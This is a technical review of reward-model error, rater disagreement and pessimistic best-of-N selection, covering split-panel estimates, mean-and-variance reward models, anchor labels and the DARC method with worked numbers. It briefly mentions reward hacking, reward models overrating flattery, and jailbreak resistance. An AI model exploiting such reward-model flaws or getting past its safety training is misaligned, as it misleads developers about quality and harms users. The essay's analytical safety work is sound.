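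| Prompt type | Mean squared gap to one half | Mean product (model error) | Half-panel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Creative writing | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The model's squared error is four times as large on factual questions as on creative writing, although raters disagree more about creative writing. The squared gaps alone don't reveal this difference because they are equal for both types. A penalty based on rater disagreement would be larger on creative writing, where the model is more accurate. With real data, the same table would show whether model error and rater noise rise together across prompt types. None of the studies above reports such a table.

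The method also works for choices. Let *q* be the probability that the model assigns to A, and record each rater's vote as 1 for A and 0 for B. The average product of *q* minus one rater's vote and *q* minus another's is (*q* − *p*)², the squared error in the predicted probability. Take a model that assigns 90% when the true share is 70%:

- Two raters both choose A 49% of the time, and the product is 0.01.
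- They disagree 42% of the time, and the product is −0.09.
- They both choose B 9% of the time, and the product is 0.81.

The average is 0.04, the square of the 20-point error. This method needs only two raters per pair, and MultiPref has four, so researchers could check whether Zhang and colleagues' models are too decisive without first sorting pairs into agreed and diverging ones.

### When the split-panel estimate fails

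The model's scores and the raters' marks must be on the same scale. If the model was trained on marks, they already are, at least roughly. For Bradley–Terry scores, a developer can fit the unit on separate data and remove the arbitrary constant by subtracting the score of one response from that of another response to the same prompt. This difference contains the errors of both responses, so the developer has to halve the average product.

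The labels must be held out from the model's training. If the model trained on ratings from one half, it will have learned some of that half's noise, so its score will be too close to that half's average and the estimated error will be too small.

The errors in the two halves must also be independent. Any preference that all raters share, such as one for long answers, becomes part of *m*, so a reward model with the same preference looks accurate and one that ignores length looks wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that question wording or answer order can shift ratings systematically, and both halves will share these effects if their raters see the same wording and order. Random answers from people with no opinion are less of a problem, because they add noise that cancels in the product.

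The method needs a manageable amount of data. If the errors are roughly normal, the products in the six-rater example have a standard deviation of about 0.60. The standard error of the estimate is then 0.07 with 80 responses and 0.02 with 1,000. Detecting a difference of 0.10 between two prompt types would take roughly 300 responses of each type. Responses to the same prompt may share errors, which would raise that number. Jiang and colleagues' data would suit the method because each of the 750 responses has 25 ratings, but 50 prompts are too few for a fine breakdown by type.

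### The two-anchor theorem

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses the same algebra to measure the errors of a group of reward models or judges. Researchers who can't observe true quality often use a stronger judge as a stand-in, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. The anchor's mistakes then appear in the measured error of every judge, so they look like an error that all the judges share. With two anchors whose errors are independent, such as the two halves of a rater panel, multiplying the error measured against one anchor by the error measured against the other removes this contamination on average.

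They checked the method on 200,000 simulated errors with a true variance of 0.625. As they increased the variance of the anchors' noise from 0 to 1, the estimate from one anchor rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the estimate from two anchors stayed between 0.621 and 0.623. This confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show that real anchors behave this way, because the simulated anchors' errors were independent by design.

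Their theorem also gives a guarantee. It takes two responses to each of *m* prompts and measures how far the judges' score difference departs from each anchor's. Half the average product of these departures is the estimated error variance, *v*. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true variance is no more than

*v* + *C*₁*C*₂√(ln(1/δ)/(2*m*)),

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the largest departures that the scoring scales allow. The theorem then converts this limit into a certificate, a bound on how much worse the selected response could be than the best candidate.

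Afrin and Shihab tried the certificate on 80 grade-school math problems. Scores ran from 0 to 1, so *C*₁ and *C*₂ were both 2. With δ = 0.025, the correction added to *v* was 0.61, while the median estimate of *v* was 0.017. They tested 855 combinations of judges, methods for combining scores and numbers of candidates, and in every case the certificate ruled out only what the range of the scores already did. The correction shrinks only as 1/√*m*, so reducing it to the size of the median estimate would take about 100,000 pairs of responses.

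Even then, the certificate would probably have remained uninformative on this task. The bound on lost quality has another term that depends only on the score range and the number of candidates. With 32 candidates, that term is about 10, but the loss can't exceed 1. A tighter version of the bound in the paper's appendix also stays at 1 if 0.017 is treated as the exact variance.

The certificate needs far more data than the split-panel estimate because it allows for the worst pattern of errors within the permitted range. An ordinary standard error is based on the scatter in the data, so it can be much smaller, but it gives no guarantee against rare, extreme errors.

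The math test also did not need two anchors, because one of them checked the final answer exactly and had no error to remove. Open-ended prompts have no such check, so a second anchor matters there, but independent anchors are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two anchors that both tracked quality and made independent errors would correlate positively, so at least one of these models was unsuitable for open-ended prompts.

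People are a more natural anchor for open-ended prompts. Two separately recruited groups, such as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers, would be a stricter test than two halves of one group. A habit found only among the crowdworkers would affect one anchor and cancel in the product, as long as the reward model had not learned it.

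## Can disagreement be predicted for a single new response?

Pessimistic selection needs an uncertainty estimate for each candidate response, but the candidates are new and have no ratings. Variance components can't provide this estimate because they are averages over many responses.

A developer can estimate how much raters disagree about each response in a rated dataset, then train a model to predict that disagreement from the text. Researchers have built several such predictors but have tested them mostly on pairs of responses or on one response per prompt. Those tests don't show whether the predictors can detect differences in rater disagreement among competing responses to the same prompt.

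### The error in one response's rating

A conditional standard error of measurement is the standard error of one particular score, rather than an average over all scores. Brennan showed how to calculate it in generalizability theory. For absolute judgements, when a random sample of raters marks each response, it is the standard deviation of that response's marks divided by the square root of the number of marks.

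Suppose four raters give response A marks of 4, 4, 5 and 4, and response B marks of 1, 5, 2 and 5. The conditional standard error is 0.25 for A and 1.03 for B, while the running example's variance components give 0.46 for both. The two methods are consistent because the squared conditional errors, averaged across many responses, equal the overall error variance.

Best-of-N depends on relative error, so if the same raters mark every candidate, an analyst should first remove each rater's general harshness. For example, the rater who gave B a 1 may have marked every answer to that prompt two points low.

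Conditional standard errors are hard to use here because four marks are too few for a reliable standard deviation, and a new response has no marks. Both problems call for using information from similar responses.

An ordinary mixed model assumes that the remainder has the same variance for every response. A location–scale model drops this assumption by adding a second equation, such as

ln σ²(*x*, *y*) = −0.92 + 0.40 × (long answer) + 0.90 × (refusal),

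where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The logarithm keeps the variance positive. With these invented coefficients, the variance is 0.40 for a short ordinary answer, 0.59 for a long one and 1.46 for a long refusal. An analyst fits the coefficients to rated responses and can then apply them to any new text.

This works even when each response has only a few marks, because errors in the individual estimates average out over thousands of responses. A third term can allow for careless raters, whose marks would otherwise make responses look divisive. But the prediction depends on the features, so two long refusals with the same features get the same predicted variance even if only one of them divides people.

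### Reward models that output a mean and a variance

A language model can replace the hand-picked features. A mean-and-variance reward model outputs two numbers for each response, an expected reward *r* and a standard deviation *s*. If the training data contain marks, developers can fit both numbers by minimizing this loss for each mark *m*:

½ ln *s*² + (*m* − *r*)²/(2*s*²).

The second term is large when a mark falls far from *r* and the model has predicted a small spread. The first term stops the model from predicting a huge spread everywhere. For a mark one point away from *r*, the loss is 1.31 at *s* = 0.5, 0.50 at *s* = 1 and 0.82 at *s* = 2.

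Over many marks, the best *s*² is the average squared distance between the marks and *r*, which includes the model's mistakes as well as the raters' disagreement. If *r* is half a point too high for some kind of response, *s*² will be too high by 0.25. The excess might be useful to a cautious selector, but it reflects only mistakes on responses like those in the training data.

Most preference data contain choices instead of marks. The usual formula, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927, treats each person's opinion of a response as a draw from a normal distribution:

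P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = Φ((*r*₁ − *r*₂)/√(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A spread learned from choices has a narrower meaning than one learned from marks. A rater's general harshness cancels in a choice, so in the running example the spread would be √0.60, or 0.77, instead of 0.92.

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced this approach to chatbot training in 2023 as distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible scores for each response. They used it to detect hidden context, such as the students' incomes in their college-admissions example. A wide predicted range suggests that something missing from the text affects people's judgements. To summarize this for a whole dataset, one can divide the variance of the predicted means by that variance plus the average *s*². This gives a predicted version of the generalizability coefficient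 for a single rating, and a low value suggests hidden context or noise.

The predicted range can also be used to select responses cautiously, by comparing a low quantile of each one's reward, a value that the reward will probably exceed. With a normal distribution, the 1% quantile is *r* − 2.33*s*. An answer that complies with a dangerous request might please raters who judge only helpfulness and alarm those who judge harm, so it could have a good average but a poor low quantile. Siththaranjan and colleagues report that their method significantly reduced a chatbot's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training. Later work on ordinary preference data was less encouraging, partly because choices contain little information about spread.

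### What choices leave undetermined

If *r*₁ − *r*₂ is 1 and both spreads are 1, Thurstone's formula gives *y*₁ a 76% chance of being preferred. The chance is the same if all three values are 0.2 or all three are 3. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove more generally that multiplying every reward and every spread by the same positive number changes no preference probability. A small quality gap with little disagreement can therefore produce the same choices as a large gap with a lot of disagreement.

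This ambiguity affects selection only with some penalties. If a developer subtracts λ*s* from *r*, multiplying *r* and *s* by 3 triples every adjusted score and leaves the ranking unchanged. If the developer subtracts the variance penalty λ*s*² instead, the ranking can change, because the penalty grows by a factor of 9 while *r* grows by a factor of 3.

Two other limits matter more for choosing among candidates. The formula contains only the sum of the two variances, so a single pair can't be used to tell which response is divisive. And when people split evenly, the gap is zero and the formula gives 50% whatever the variances are, so an evenly split pair on its own can't be used to tell how strongly people disagree.

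Comparing more responses to the same prompt would help. After fixing the scale and the zero point, two responses give only one preference share for two unknowns. Five responses compared in every pair give ten shares for eight unknowns, which is usually enough in principle. Preference datasets rarely contain that many comparisons for one prompt, so a model has to infer the spread from similar responses to other prompts. When Fang and colleagues trained a mean-and-variance model on choices alone, its predicted spreads were strongly correlated with its predicted means and so added little information.

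### Using the strength of a preference

Zhang and colleagues got more information from each choice by using the strength of the preference. Their model treats a difference between two rewards of less than 0.5 as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. These fixed cut-offs give the scale a unit. They also help distinguish indifference from conflict, which a simple choice can't do. For example, when the average difference is zero and the standard deviation across raters is 0.4, about 79% of raters will declare a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 3, only 13% will declare a tie, while 31% will significantly prefer one response and 31% the other.

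Zhang and colleagues trained the model to match the full distribution of raters' labels. The training also allows for correlation between a rater's opinions of the two responses, which they assume is higher when more raters declare a tie. For HelpSteer2, where raters give each response a mark from 1 to 5, they trained a second kind of model that predicts the share of raters who will give each mark. They treat a response as divisive if this model predicts that both 1 and 5 are likely.

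The table gives each model's AUROC for picking out pairs on which raters significantly preferred opposite responses. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, aggregated labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 loss | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
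| Mean and variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Predicted share of each mark | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a loss that uses only which response won. Here, it was much worse at predicting preferences than a standard reward model. Using graded labels brought accuracy back to the standard model's level and raised the AUROC on MultiPref by 0.16.

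That gain looks larger than it is because the Bradley–Terry model started with an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than chance. If 15 in 100 pairs are divisive and the scores of both divisive and non-divisive pairs are normally distributed, then at an AUROC of 0.65 the 15 highest-scoring pairs would include about four divisive ones, compared with two by chance.

On MultiPref, a much simpler rule does almost as well as the mean-and-variance model, which has an AUROC of 0.62. Treating a small gap in Nemotron's scores as a sign of disagreement gave an AUROC of 0.40, so treating a large gap as the sign gives 0.60. The mean-and-variance model's result is therefore weak evidence that it has learned how much people disagree about each response.

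Zhang and colleagues also applied the HelpSteer2 model to WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests for which nobody had collected conflicting ratings. For each prompt, they averaged the predicted divisiveness of responses from five leading language models. Among the 50 prompts with the highest averages, 8 were underspecified and 21 had some models complying while others refused. Conflicts over refusal caused only 4% of the disagreements they had examined in HelpSteer2, so the model may detect these conflicts better than it detects differences of taste. They didn't examine a random sample of WildBench prompts for comparison.

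### Anchor labels

Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding a second kind of data, anchor labels, which record whether a response is above a threshold. Each response gets two labels, one for a low threshold τ₁ and one for a high threshold τ₂, which together sort responses into bad, normal and good.

Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the normal-curve values for the chances of passing the two thresholds. The spread and mean are then

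*s* = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(*z*₁ − *z*₂) and *r* = τ₁ + *s**z*₁.

With thresholds of 2 and 4, if 84% of people would rate a response above 2 and 16% would rate it above 4, then *z*₁ is 1 and *z*₂ is −1, so the mean is 3 and the spread is 1. If the shares for a second response are 69% and 31%, its mean is also 3 but its spread is 2. People choosing between the two responses would split evenly, so neither spread could be inferred from their choices.

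The model fits the choices and the anchor labels together. Fang and colleagues prove that its estimates of both functions converge to the true ones as the data grow, at a rate limited by the smaller of the two datasets. In a simulation with known means and spreads, the model recovered both.

The theory assumes that anchor labels and choices come from the same distribution of opinions. But in the experiments on real data, the labels came from a single published reward model or from a DeepSeek judge with random sampling turned off. Fang and colleagues scored every response once and placed the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. A single score per response contains no disagreement, so these labels show how hard that scorer's verdict is to predict, not how much people differ. They did not compare the predicted spreads with the spread of human ratings.

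A developer could get better anchors from HelpSteer2's individual ratings by using the share of raters who scored a response at least 3 and the share who scored it 5.

The table shows how often models trained on MultiPref picked the better response on two benchmarks. RewardBench mostly contains pairs with one clearly better answer, and PPE-P contains choices made by people. The anchor labels came from the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

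| Benchmark | Model size | Bradley–Terry | Mean and variance, no anchors | Mean and variance, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1 billion | 44.7% | 48.1% | 58.6% |
| RewardBench | 3 billion | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| RewardBench | 8 billion | 72.6% | 78.3% | 83.1% |
| PPE-P | 1 billion | 55.6% | 56.8% | 55.7% |
| PPE-P | 3 billion | 59.3% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| PPE-P | 8 billion | 60.4% | 60.9% | 61.0% |

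Anchors helped a lot on RewardBench but hardly at all on PPE-P. The judge was also more accurate on RewardBench (81.7%) than on PPE-P (57.6%), as one would expect if the reward model had mainly learned the judge's judgments. The comparison doesn't include a Bradley–Terry model given the same extra labels, which would have tested this.

The predicted spread did seem useful for choosing among responses. Fang and colleagues selected from up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts. Ranking by a low quantile of the predicted distribution gave better results than ranking by a higher one. A larger reward model judged the chosen responses, so this test doesn't show whether people would have preferred them.

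### Asking a language model how people would vote

Developers could ask a language model what share of raters would favor each answer, instead of training a special reward model. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this on HelpSteer2 preferences, hate speech and the emotions in online posts. They gave models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters the same guidelines as the human annotators. They calculated the variance *p*(1 − *p*) from each predicted share *p* and correlated it with the variance of the human labels.

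The best correlation on HelpSteer2 was only 0.23. Each item had few human labels, so even a perfect prediction of the population's vote would have had a correlation well below 1. The task also concerns disagreement over a choice between two answers, which depends partly on how close they are in quality.

Asking a model for a percentage gave a higher correlation in 95% of comparisons than asking it for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers. Repeated answers from one model mostly reflect its confidence about which label the majority chose. If raters split 60–40 and the model is correctly certain of the majority label, it will give that label all ten times and miss the 40% who disagree.

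Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models built from the same base model and trained on problems with checkable answers. On items where people split almost evenly, the reasoning models predicted the human shares more closely than the chat models did in only 18% of comparisons. Making them reason for longer rarely helped. But asking the chat models to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

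The researchers read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model treated all annotators as applying the guidelines the same way, while the other model accounted for their different backgrounds. Training on problems with one right answer may encourage the reasoning model's approach. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

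Neither type did well on the most divided HelpSteer2 items. On each of these, between a third and a half of the raters were in the minority, so always guessing 50% would never be off by more than 17 percentage points. The best model was off by 18 points on average. But always guessing 50% would be useless for selection, because it can't rank one item above another.

Small models fine-tuned on human labels predicted disagreement over hate speech better than the language models did, with a correlation of 0.55, but on HelpSteer2 their correlation was close to zero. Disagreement about chatbot answers may be harder to learn from a few thousand examples because it has many causes.

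### Rewording the response

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates disagreement using an ordinary reward model and no human labels. A language model rewrites a response several times, keeping its facts, numbers, names and tone and staying within 10% of its length. The reward model scores each version, and the standard deviation of the scores stands in for human disagreement. DARC then uses this figure to choose cautiously among responses.

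In generalizability theory, this treats wording as a facet. It directly measures how sensitive the reward model is to wording, which is a kind of model error, so any link with human disagreement has to be shown with data.

To test the link, Zou and colleagues collected five people's ratings, from 0 to 10, of one response to each of 500 prompts. The rewording figure had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the standard deviation of the human ratings, or 0.41 after controlling for average reward and response length. Of the 100 responses with the highest rewording figures, 64 were also among the 100 that people disagreed on most, compared with 20 expected by chance.

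These are the strongest results for any predictor of human disagreement discussed here, but some of the figures are puzzling. The 95% confidence interval for the main correlation runs from 0.42 to 0.70, so the estimate of 0.65 lies near the top. Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement, was 0.31, but a rank correlation of 0.65 usually comes with a tau of about 0.47. Ties among the human ratings may explain part of that difference. A standard deviation estimated from five ratings is also off by about 35%, so a high correlation should be hard to reach unless some responses are much more divisive than others.

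Zou and colleagues describe the figure as a screening signal, not a calibrated estimate, and list cases where it fails. The false positives, where the score moved but people agreed, were mostly simple tasks with one right answer. One was a riddle asking what position you are in after overtaking the second person in a race. Raters agreed about the correct answer, but small changes in presentation moved the reward score considerably. Others involved arithmetic and extracting names from a text, where formatting affected the reward score.

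The false negatives were more varied. One answer to a probability question stopped before giving the final number, and raters disagreed sharply about how much that mattered, with a standard deviation of 1.64. Every rewritten version stopped at the same point, so the reward score hardly changed. Zou and colleagues argue that developers should catch incomplete or incorrect answers by other means. But another false negative was a set of ideas for turning famous artworks into activities for children, where raters had different tastes, which is the kind of disagreement the method is supposed to detect.

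The examples also contain errors or unexplained calculations. The rewording figure for the riddle is 1.195 in one place and 3.195 in another. Some human standard deviations are between 0.01 and 0.04, but five whole-number ratings can't produce a nonzero value below 0.45. Some false positives have lower rewording figures than some false negatives, so no single cut-off could have separated the high predictions from the low ones.

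Rewording has a more basic limitation. If a reward model overrates flattery and every reworded version keeps it, all the scores will be too high by about the same amount, so comparing them won't reveal the error. Zou and colleagues therefore also tried rewrites that remove flattery, padding and rigid formatting, as well as an equal mix of these rewrites and rewordings. They compared the three approaches on all the responses and on a subset chosen to contain such features.

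| Type of rewrite | Correlation, all responses | Correlation after controls | Correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same style | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Flattery, padding and formatting removed | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Half of each | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The mix did best in every column, though only slightly better than same-style rewrites on the full set. Removing a feature works only if the developer already suspects that the reward model overrates it.

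Zou and colleagues report that using eight versions of each response adds about 2% to the running time. That figure appears to cover only scoring the versions, because the time spent generating text stays the same in their measurements, even though writing eight versions of each of 16 candidates would mean generating 128 more responses.

### Differences within a prompt

The 0.65 correlation comes from 500 prompts with one response each. It could arise entirely because some prompts, such as political questions, divide people whatever the answer is. A predictor that only recognized such prompts would not help choose among answers to the same prompt. Ni and colleagues' correlations have the same limitation because they are also calculated across separate items.

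Jiang and colleagues' data would allow a better test, because 25 ratings per response are enough to estimate the standard deviation for one response to within about 14%. A researcher could calculate the predicted and observed standard deviations for every response, subtract each prompt's average from both, and correlate the differences. With 15 responses per prompt, the researcher could also measure how often a predictor identifies the most divisive one.

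## Can rater variance serve as the penalty in pessimistic selection?

Suppose a developer could perfectly predict the standard deviation of raters' scores for every new response. Subtracting it from the reward score would correct errors in the reward score only if raters tend to disagree about the responses that the reward model overrates. A developer might also subtract it to avoid answers that some people dislike. The theory of pessimistic selection addresses the first purpose by setting out what a penalty for errors must do.

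### What the penalty must guarantee

The theory comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions from a fixed set of records and can't try anything new. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, require a penalty that, with high probability, is at least as large as the estimation error for every available action. For best-of-N, let *t*(*x*, *y*) be the true quality of a response, on the same scale as the reward score. The requirement is

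|*r*(*x*, *y*) − *t*(*x*, *y*)| ≤ *u*(*x*, *y*) for all N candidates at once.

Let *y** be the best candidate and *ŷ* the one with the highest value of *r* − *u*. Then, leaving out the prompt,

*t*(*ŷ*) ≥ *r*(*ŷ*) − *u*(*ŷ*) ≥ *r*(*y**) − *u*(*y**) ≥ *t*(*y**) − 2*u*(*y**).

The first and last steps use the bound, and the middle step holds because *ŷ* has the highest penalized score. The selected response is therefore worse than the best one by at most 2*u*(*y**), however uncertain the other scores are. For ordinary best-of-N, the same steps limit the loss only to *u*(*y**) + *u*(*ŷ*). If *u* is 0.2 for the best candidate and 2 for a strange one, pessimistic selection loses at most 0.4, while best-of-N could lose 2.2 by selecting the strange one.

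Pessimism removes the part of the loss that Jin and colleagues call "spurious correlation", which occurs when a poorly measured option looks good by chance. It can't remove the rest, because if the data contain little information about the best response, *u*(*y**) is large and no method can find that response reliably.

The bound must hold for all candidates at once because selection favors those for which it fails. If each of 16 intervals has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 56%. Dividing each interval's 5% error rate by 16 keeps that chance below 5%, but widens a normal interval from ±1.96 to ±2.96 standard errors.

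The penalty must also be reasonably tight. A *u* equal to the full width of the rating scale satisfies the bound, but it is the same for every candidate and so doesn't affect which one is selected. Yu and colleagues want a penalized score that stays below the true reward but close to it for good responses. They prove that their penalty for unfamiliar responses beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified linear-reward setting, under assumptions they describe as somewhat strong.

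Rater spread does not meet the requirement by itself, because it measures how much raters differ from each other, not how far the reward model's prediction is from their average rating. If half the raters give an answer 1, half give it 5 and the model predicts 3, the spread is 2 but the prediction matches the average exactly. If every rater gives an answer 2 and the model predicts 4, the spread is zero but the error is 2.

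### Penalties that cancel

A penalty that depends only on the prompt is equal for all N candidates, so it doesn't change their order. Neither does shrinking all the scores toward the prompt's average by the same factor.

This rules out most of what a G-study produces. A developer could estimate variance components separately for factual questions and for creative writing, but all candidates for one prompt would still share the same values.

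The cancellation also occurs in training. Liu and colleagues write the usual objective as the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the original model. The model that maximizes this objective gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(*r*/τ), where *r* is the response's reward. Subtracting a constant from every score for a prompt multiplies all these products by the same factor, which cancels when they are scaled to add up to 1.

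Knowing that scores are unreliable for a type of prompt can still help a developer decide how far to train. Raising τ for those prompts keeps the trained model closer to the original. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, a τ of 0.5 makes the higher-scoring one 7.4 times as likely as the other, while a τ of 2 makes it only 1.6 times as likely.

A constant penalty also matters when a system compares scores with a fixed threshold. Suppose a chatbot passes a question to a person unless its best answer scores at least 3 after the penalty. If that answer scores 3.4 before the penalty, it meets the threshold with a penalty of 0.2 but not with a penalty of 0.6. The penalty also matters when a developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps the best for training, because a larger penalty on one type of prompt removes more of the responses to it. Both uses need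 scores that are comparable across prompts, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't guarantee.

### Equal noise weakens selection but doesn't make it harmful

Suppose the true quality of the candidates for a prompt has a variance of 0.40, and each candidate's score is its true quality plus independent normal noise with a variance of 0.60, so the scores have a total variance of 1. These are the response and remainder components from the running example, so the score is as noisy as one rater's mark.

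On average, the highest of 16 such scores is 1.77 above the mean. Quality accounts for 40% of the variance in scores, so the selected response is on average 0.40 × 1.77 = 0.71 better than a random one, and its score overstates that gain by the remaining 1.06. If the score measured quality perfectly, the gain would have been √0.40 × 1.77 = 1.12.

| Candidates | Highest score above the mean | True gain | Overstatement |
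|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.94 | 1.41 |

Drawing more candidates makes the winning score more misleading, but the true gain keeps rising. A penalty can't improve the choice here because the right correction would multiply every score's lead by 0.40, which makes the estimate for the winner more accurate without changing which candidate wins.

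The size of the noise affects how many candidates are worth drawing. In this example, going from 16 candidates to 64 adds 0.23 to the true gain, but it would add 0.33 if the error variance were 0.10 instead of 0.60. A developer with a limited budget could therefore draw more candidates for prompt types where the score is more accurate.

### Unequal noise can reverse the choice

Suppose the error variance differs between candidates, and true quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Response A scores 2.3 with an error variance of 1.5, and response B scores 2.0 with an error variance of 0.2. The best estimate of each response's quality is its score divided by 1 plus its error variance, which is 2.3/2.5 = 0.92 for A and 2.0/1.2 = 1.67 for B. Best-of-N selects A, although B is probably better.

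This calculation doesn't assume risk aversion, so even a developer who cares only about average quality should discount the noisier score more. Subtracting λ times the standard deviation of the error also selects B if λ is above 0.39.

Shrinking and subtracting a penalty can rank responses differently when scores are below the mean, because shrinking raises those scores. A score of −1.0 with an error variance of 1.5 becomes −0.40, while a score of −0.8 with an error variance of 0.2 becomes −0.67. The noisier response is then the better choice, but a penalty would push its score further below the other's. This rarely matters with 16 candidates, because the leading scores are nearly always above the mean.

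Unequal noise can make selection harmful if the noisiest responses are also worse. Suppose ordinary responses have accurate scores with a standard deviation of 1. A rare kind of response is always 2 points worse than average, but its scores have a standard deviation of 3. An ordinary response usually wins when there are few candidates, but with enough candidates the highest score almost always belongs to the rare kind, and the selected response is 2 points worse than a random one. A large penalty on the rare kind would prevent this. Rater variance would work as that penalty only if people disagreed more about the rare responses than about the others.

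Even with a penalty that tracks the error, pessimistic selection can miss good options. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic rule avoids options with little data even when their true value might be high. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes a result comparing three rules for choosing among a fixed set of options. Choosing the highest estimate, the highest estimate plus an uncertainty bonus, or the highest estimate minus an uncertainty penalty is optimal in the worst case, and each rule can beat the others on particular problems. Pessimism does better when the data often include good options.

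### A guarantee from human ratings

Rater spread does help to bound an error if people have rated the candidates themselves. Zou and colleagues give such a bound for DARC, their method for cautious selection. Suppose *n* independent raters mark each of N candidates on a scale of width *R*. Let *m̂*(*y*) be a candidate's average mark and *ŝ*(*y*) the standard deviation of its marks. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every candidate's population average is at least

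*m̂*(*y*) − *c* *ŝ*(*y*)√(ln(N/δ)/*n*) − *cR* ln(N/δ)/*n*,

where *c* is a fixed constant. The middle term is a multiple of the standard error, *ŝ*/√*n*. The proof bounds each candidate separately and then adds up the chances of failure, so the same people can rate all the candidates.

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the choice, but it does determine whether the bound is meaningful as a guarantee. In their study of disagreement among raw candidates, Zou and colleagues collected five ratings from 0 to 10 for each of five candidates. With those numbers and δ = 0.05, the explicit constants in their appendix make the last term about 31 points, though the scale spans only 10. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 125 raters per candidate. They acknowledge that the constants are not tight. They use the bound to justify the form of the penalty, then tune its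 size on separate data.

The table below uses the same constants to compare two invented responses, C and D, after subtracting only the middle term. C has an average of 8.0 and a spread of 2.0, and D has an average of 7.6 and a spread of 0.5.

| Raters per response | C after penalty | D after penalty | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.09 | 6.87 | D |
| 50 | 7.08 | 7.37 | D |
| 500 | 7.71 | 7.53 | C |

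C's lead could easily be luck with few raters, but with 500 it is almost certainly real, so the rule selects C even though people disagree about it just as much.

*Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) also reports that the penalty helped less as data grew, in a simulated decision problem without reward models. Subtracting 0.75 standard deviations from each estimate improved the results by 0.053 with the least data and by 0.004 with the most. Without the penalty, the program chose an action that had little data behind it 49% of the time at first and 2% at the end. With the penalty, it chose that action 23% and then 0.1% of the time.

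DARC's bound requires people to rate every candidate, which isn't practical for a chatbot in use. Zou and colleagues therefore substitute the average and spread of reward scores across reworded versions of a response. They don't claim that the guarantee carries over. Instead, they prove that the substitution costs little if two conditions hold for every candidate. The reward model's average must be within ε₁ of the raters' average, and its spread must be within ε₂ of theirs. The selected response's lower bound then falls short of the best one by at most

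2ε₁ + 2*c*ε₂√(ln(N/δ)/*n*).

But ε₁ is the reward model's own error, which is what the penalty was supposed to guard against. If the reward model overrates one flattering answer by 2 points, ε₁ is at least 2 and the theorem allows a loss of 4 points or more. The rank correlation of 0.65 between the two measures of spread doesn't limit ε₁ or ε₂.

### Standard error and rater spread

When every candidate has the same number of raters, the standard error is proportional to the rater spread, so either can serve as the penalty after adjusting λ. When the number of raters varies, the two penalties can rank responses differently. A response with a spread of 2.0 and 400 ratings has a standard error of 0.10, while one with a spread of 0.5 and four ratings has a standard error of 0.25. Penalizing uncertainty about the mean rating (the standard error) therefore lowers the second response's score more,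 whereas penalizing disagreement (the spread) lowers the first's more.

A reward model's scores nearly always rest on different numbers of ratings, even though a new response has no ratings of its own, because the model generalizes from ratings of similar responses. If a score effectively averages *k* ratings, rater noise adds an error of about the rater spread divided by √*k*. With the running example's spread of 0.92, that error is 0.09 for a familiar kind of response with *k* = 100 and 0.65 for an unusual one with *k* = 2. Rater spread would have to vary sevenfold to cause the same difference. Much of the variation in *u* therefore likely comes from how familiar a response is, which rater spread doesn't measure. This calculation covers only label noise. The model may also generalize wrongly, and more ratings of the same kind wouldn't reveal that.

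### DARC's entropic rule

DARC's main rule penalizes disagreement itself. It selects the response with the highest entropic value,

*V*(*y*) = −(1/β) ln E[e^(−β*R*(*y*))],

where *R*(*y*) is now the rating of a randomly chosen person and β > 0 sets the strength of the caution. The exponential gives low ratings extra weight. If half the raters give a response 5 and half give it 1, the average is 3, but the entropic value is 2.80 at β = 0.1 and 1.67 at β = 1. At β = 1 the rule would therefore prefer a response that everyone rates 2.

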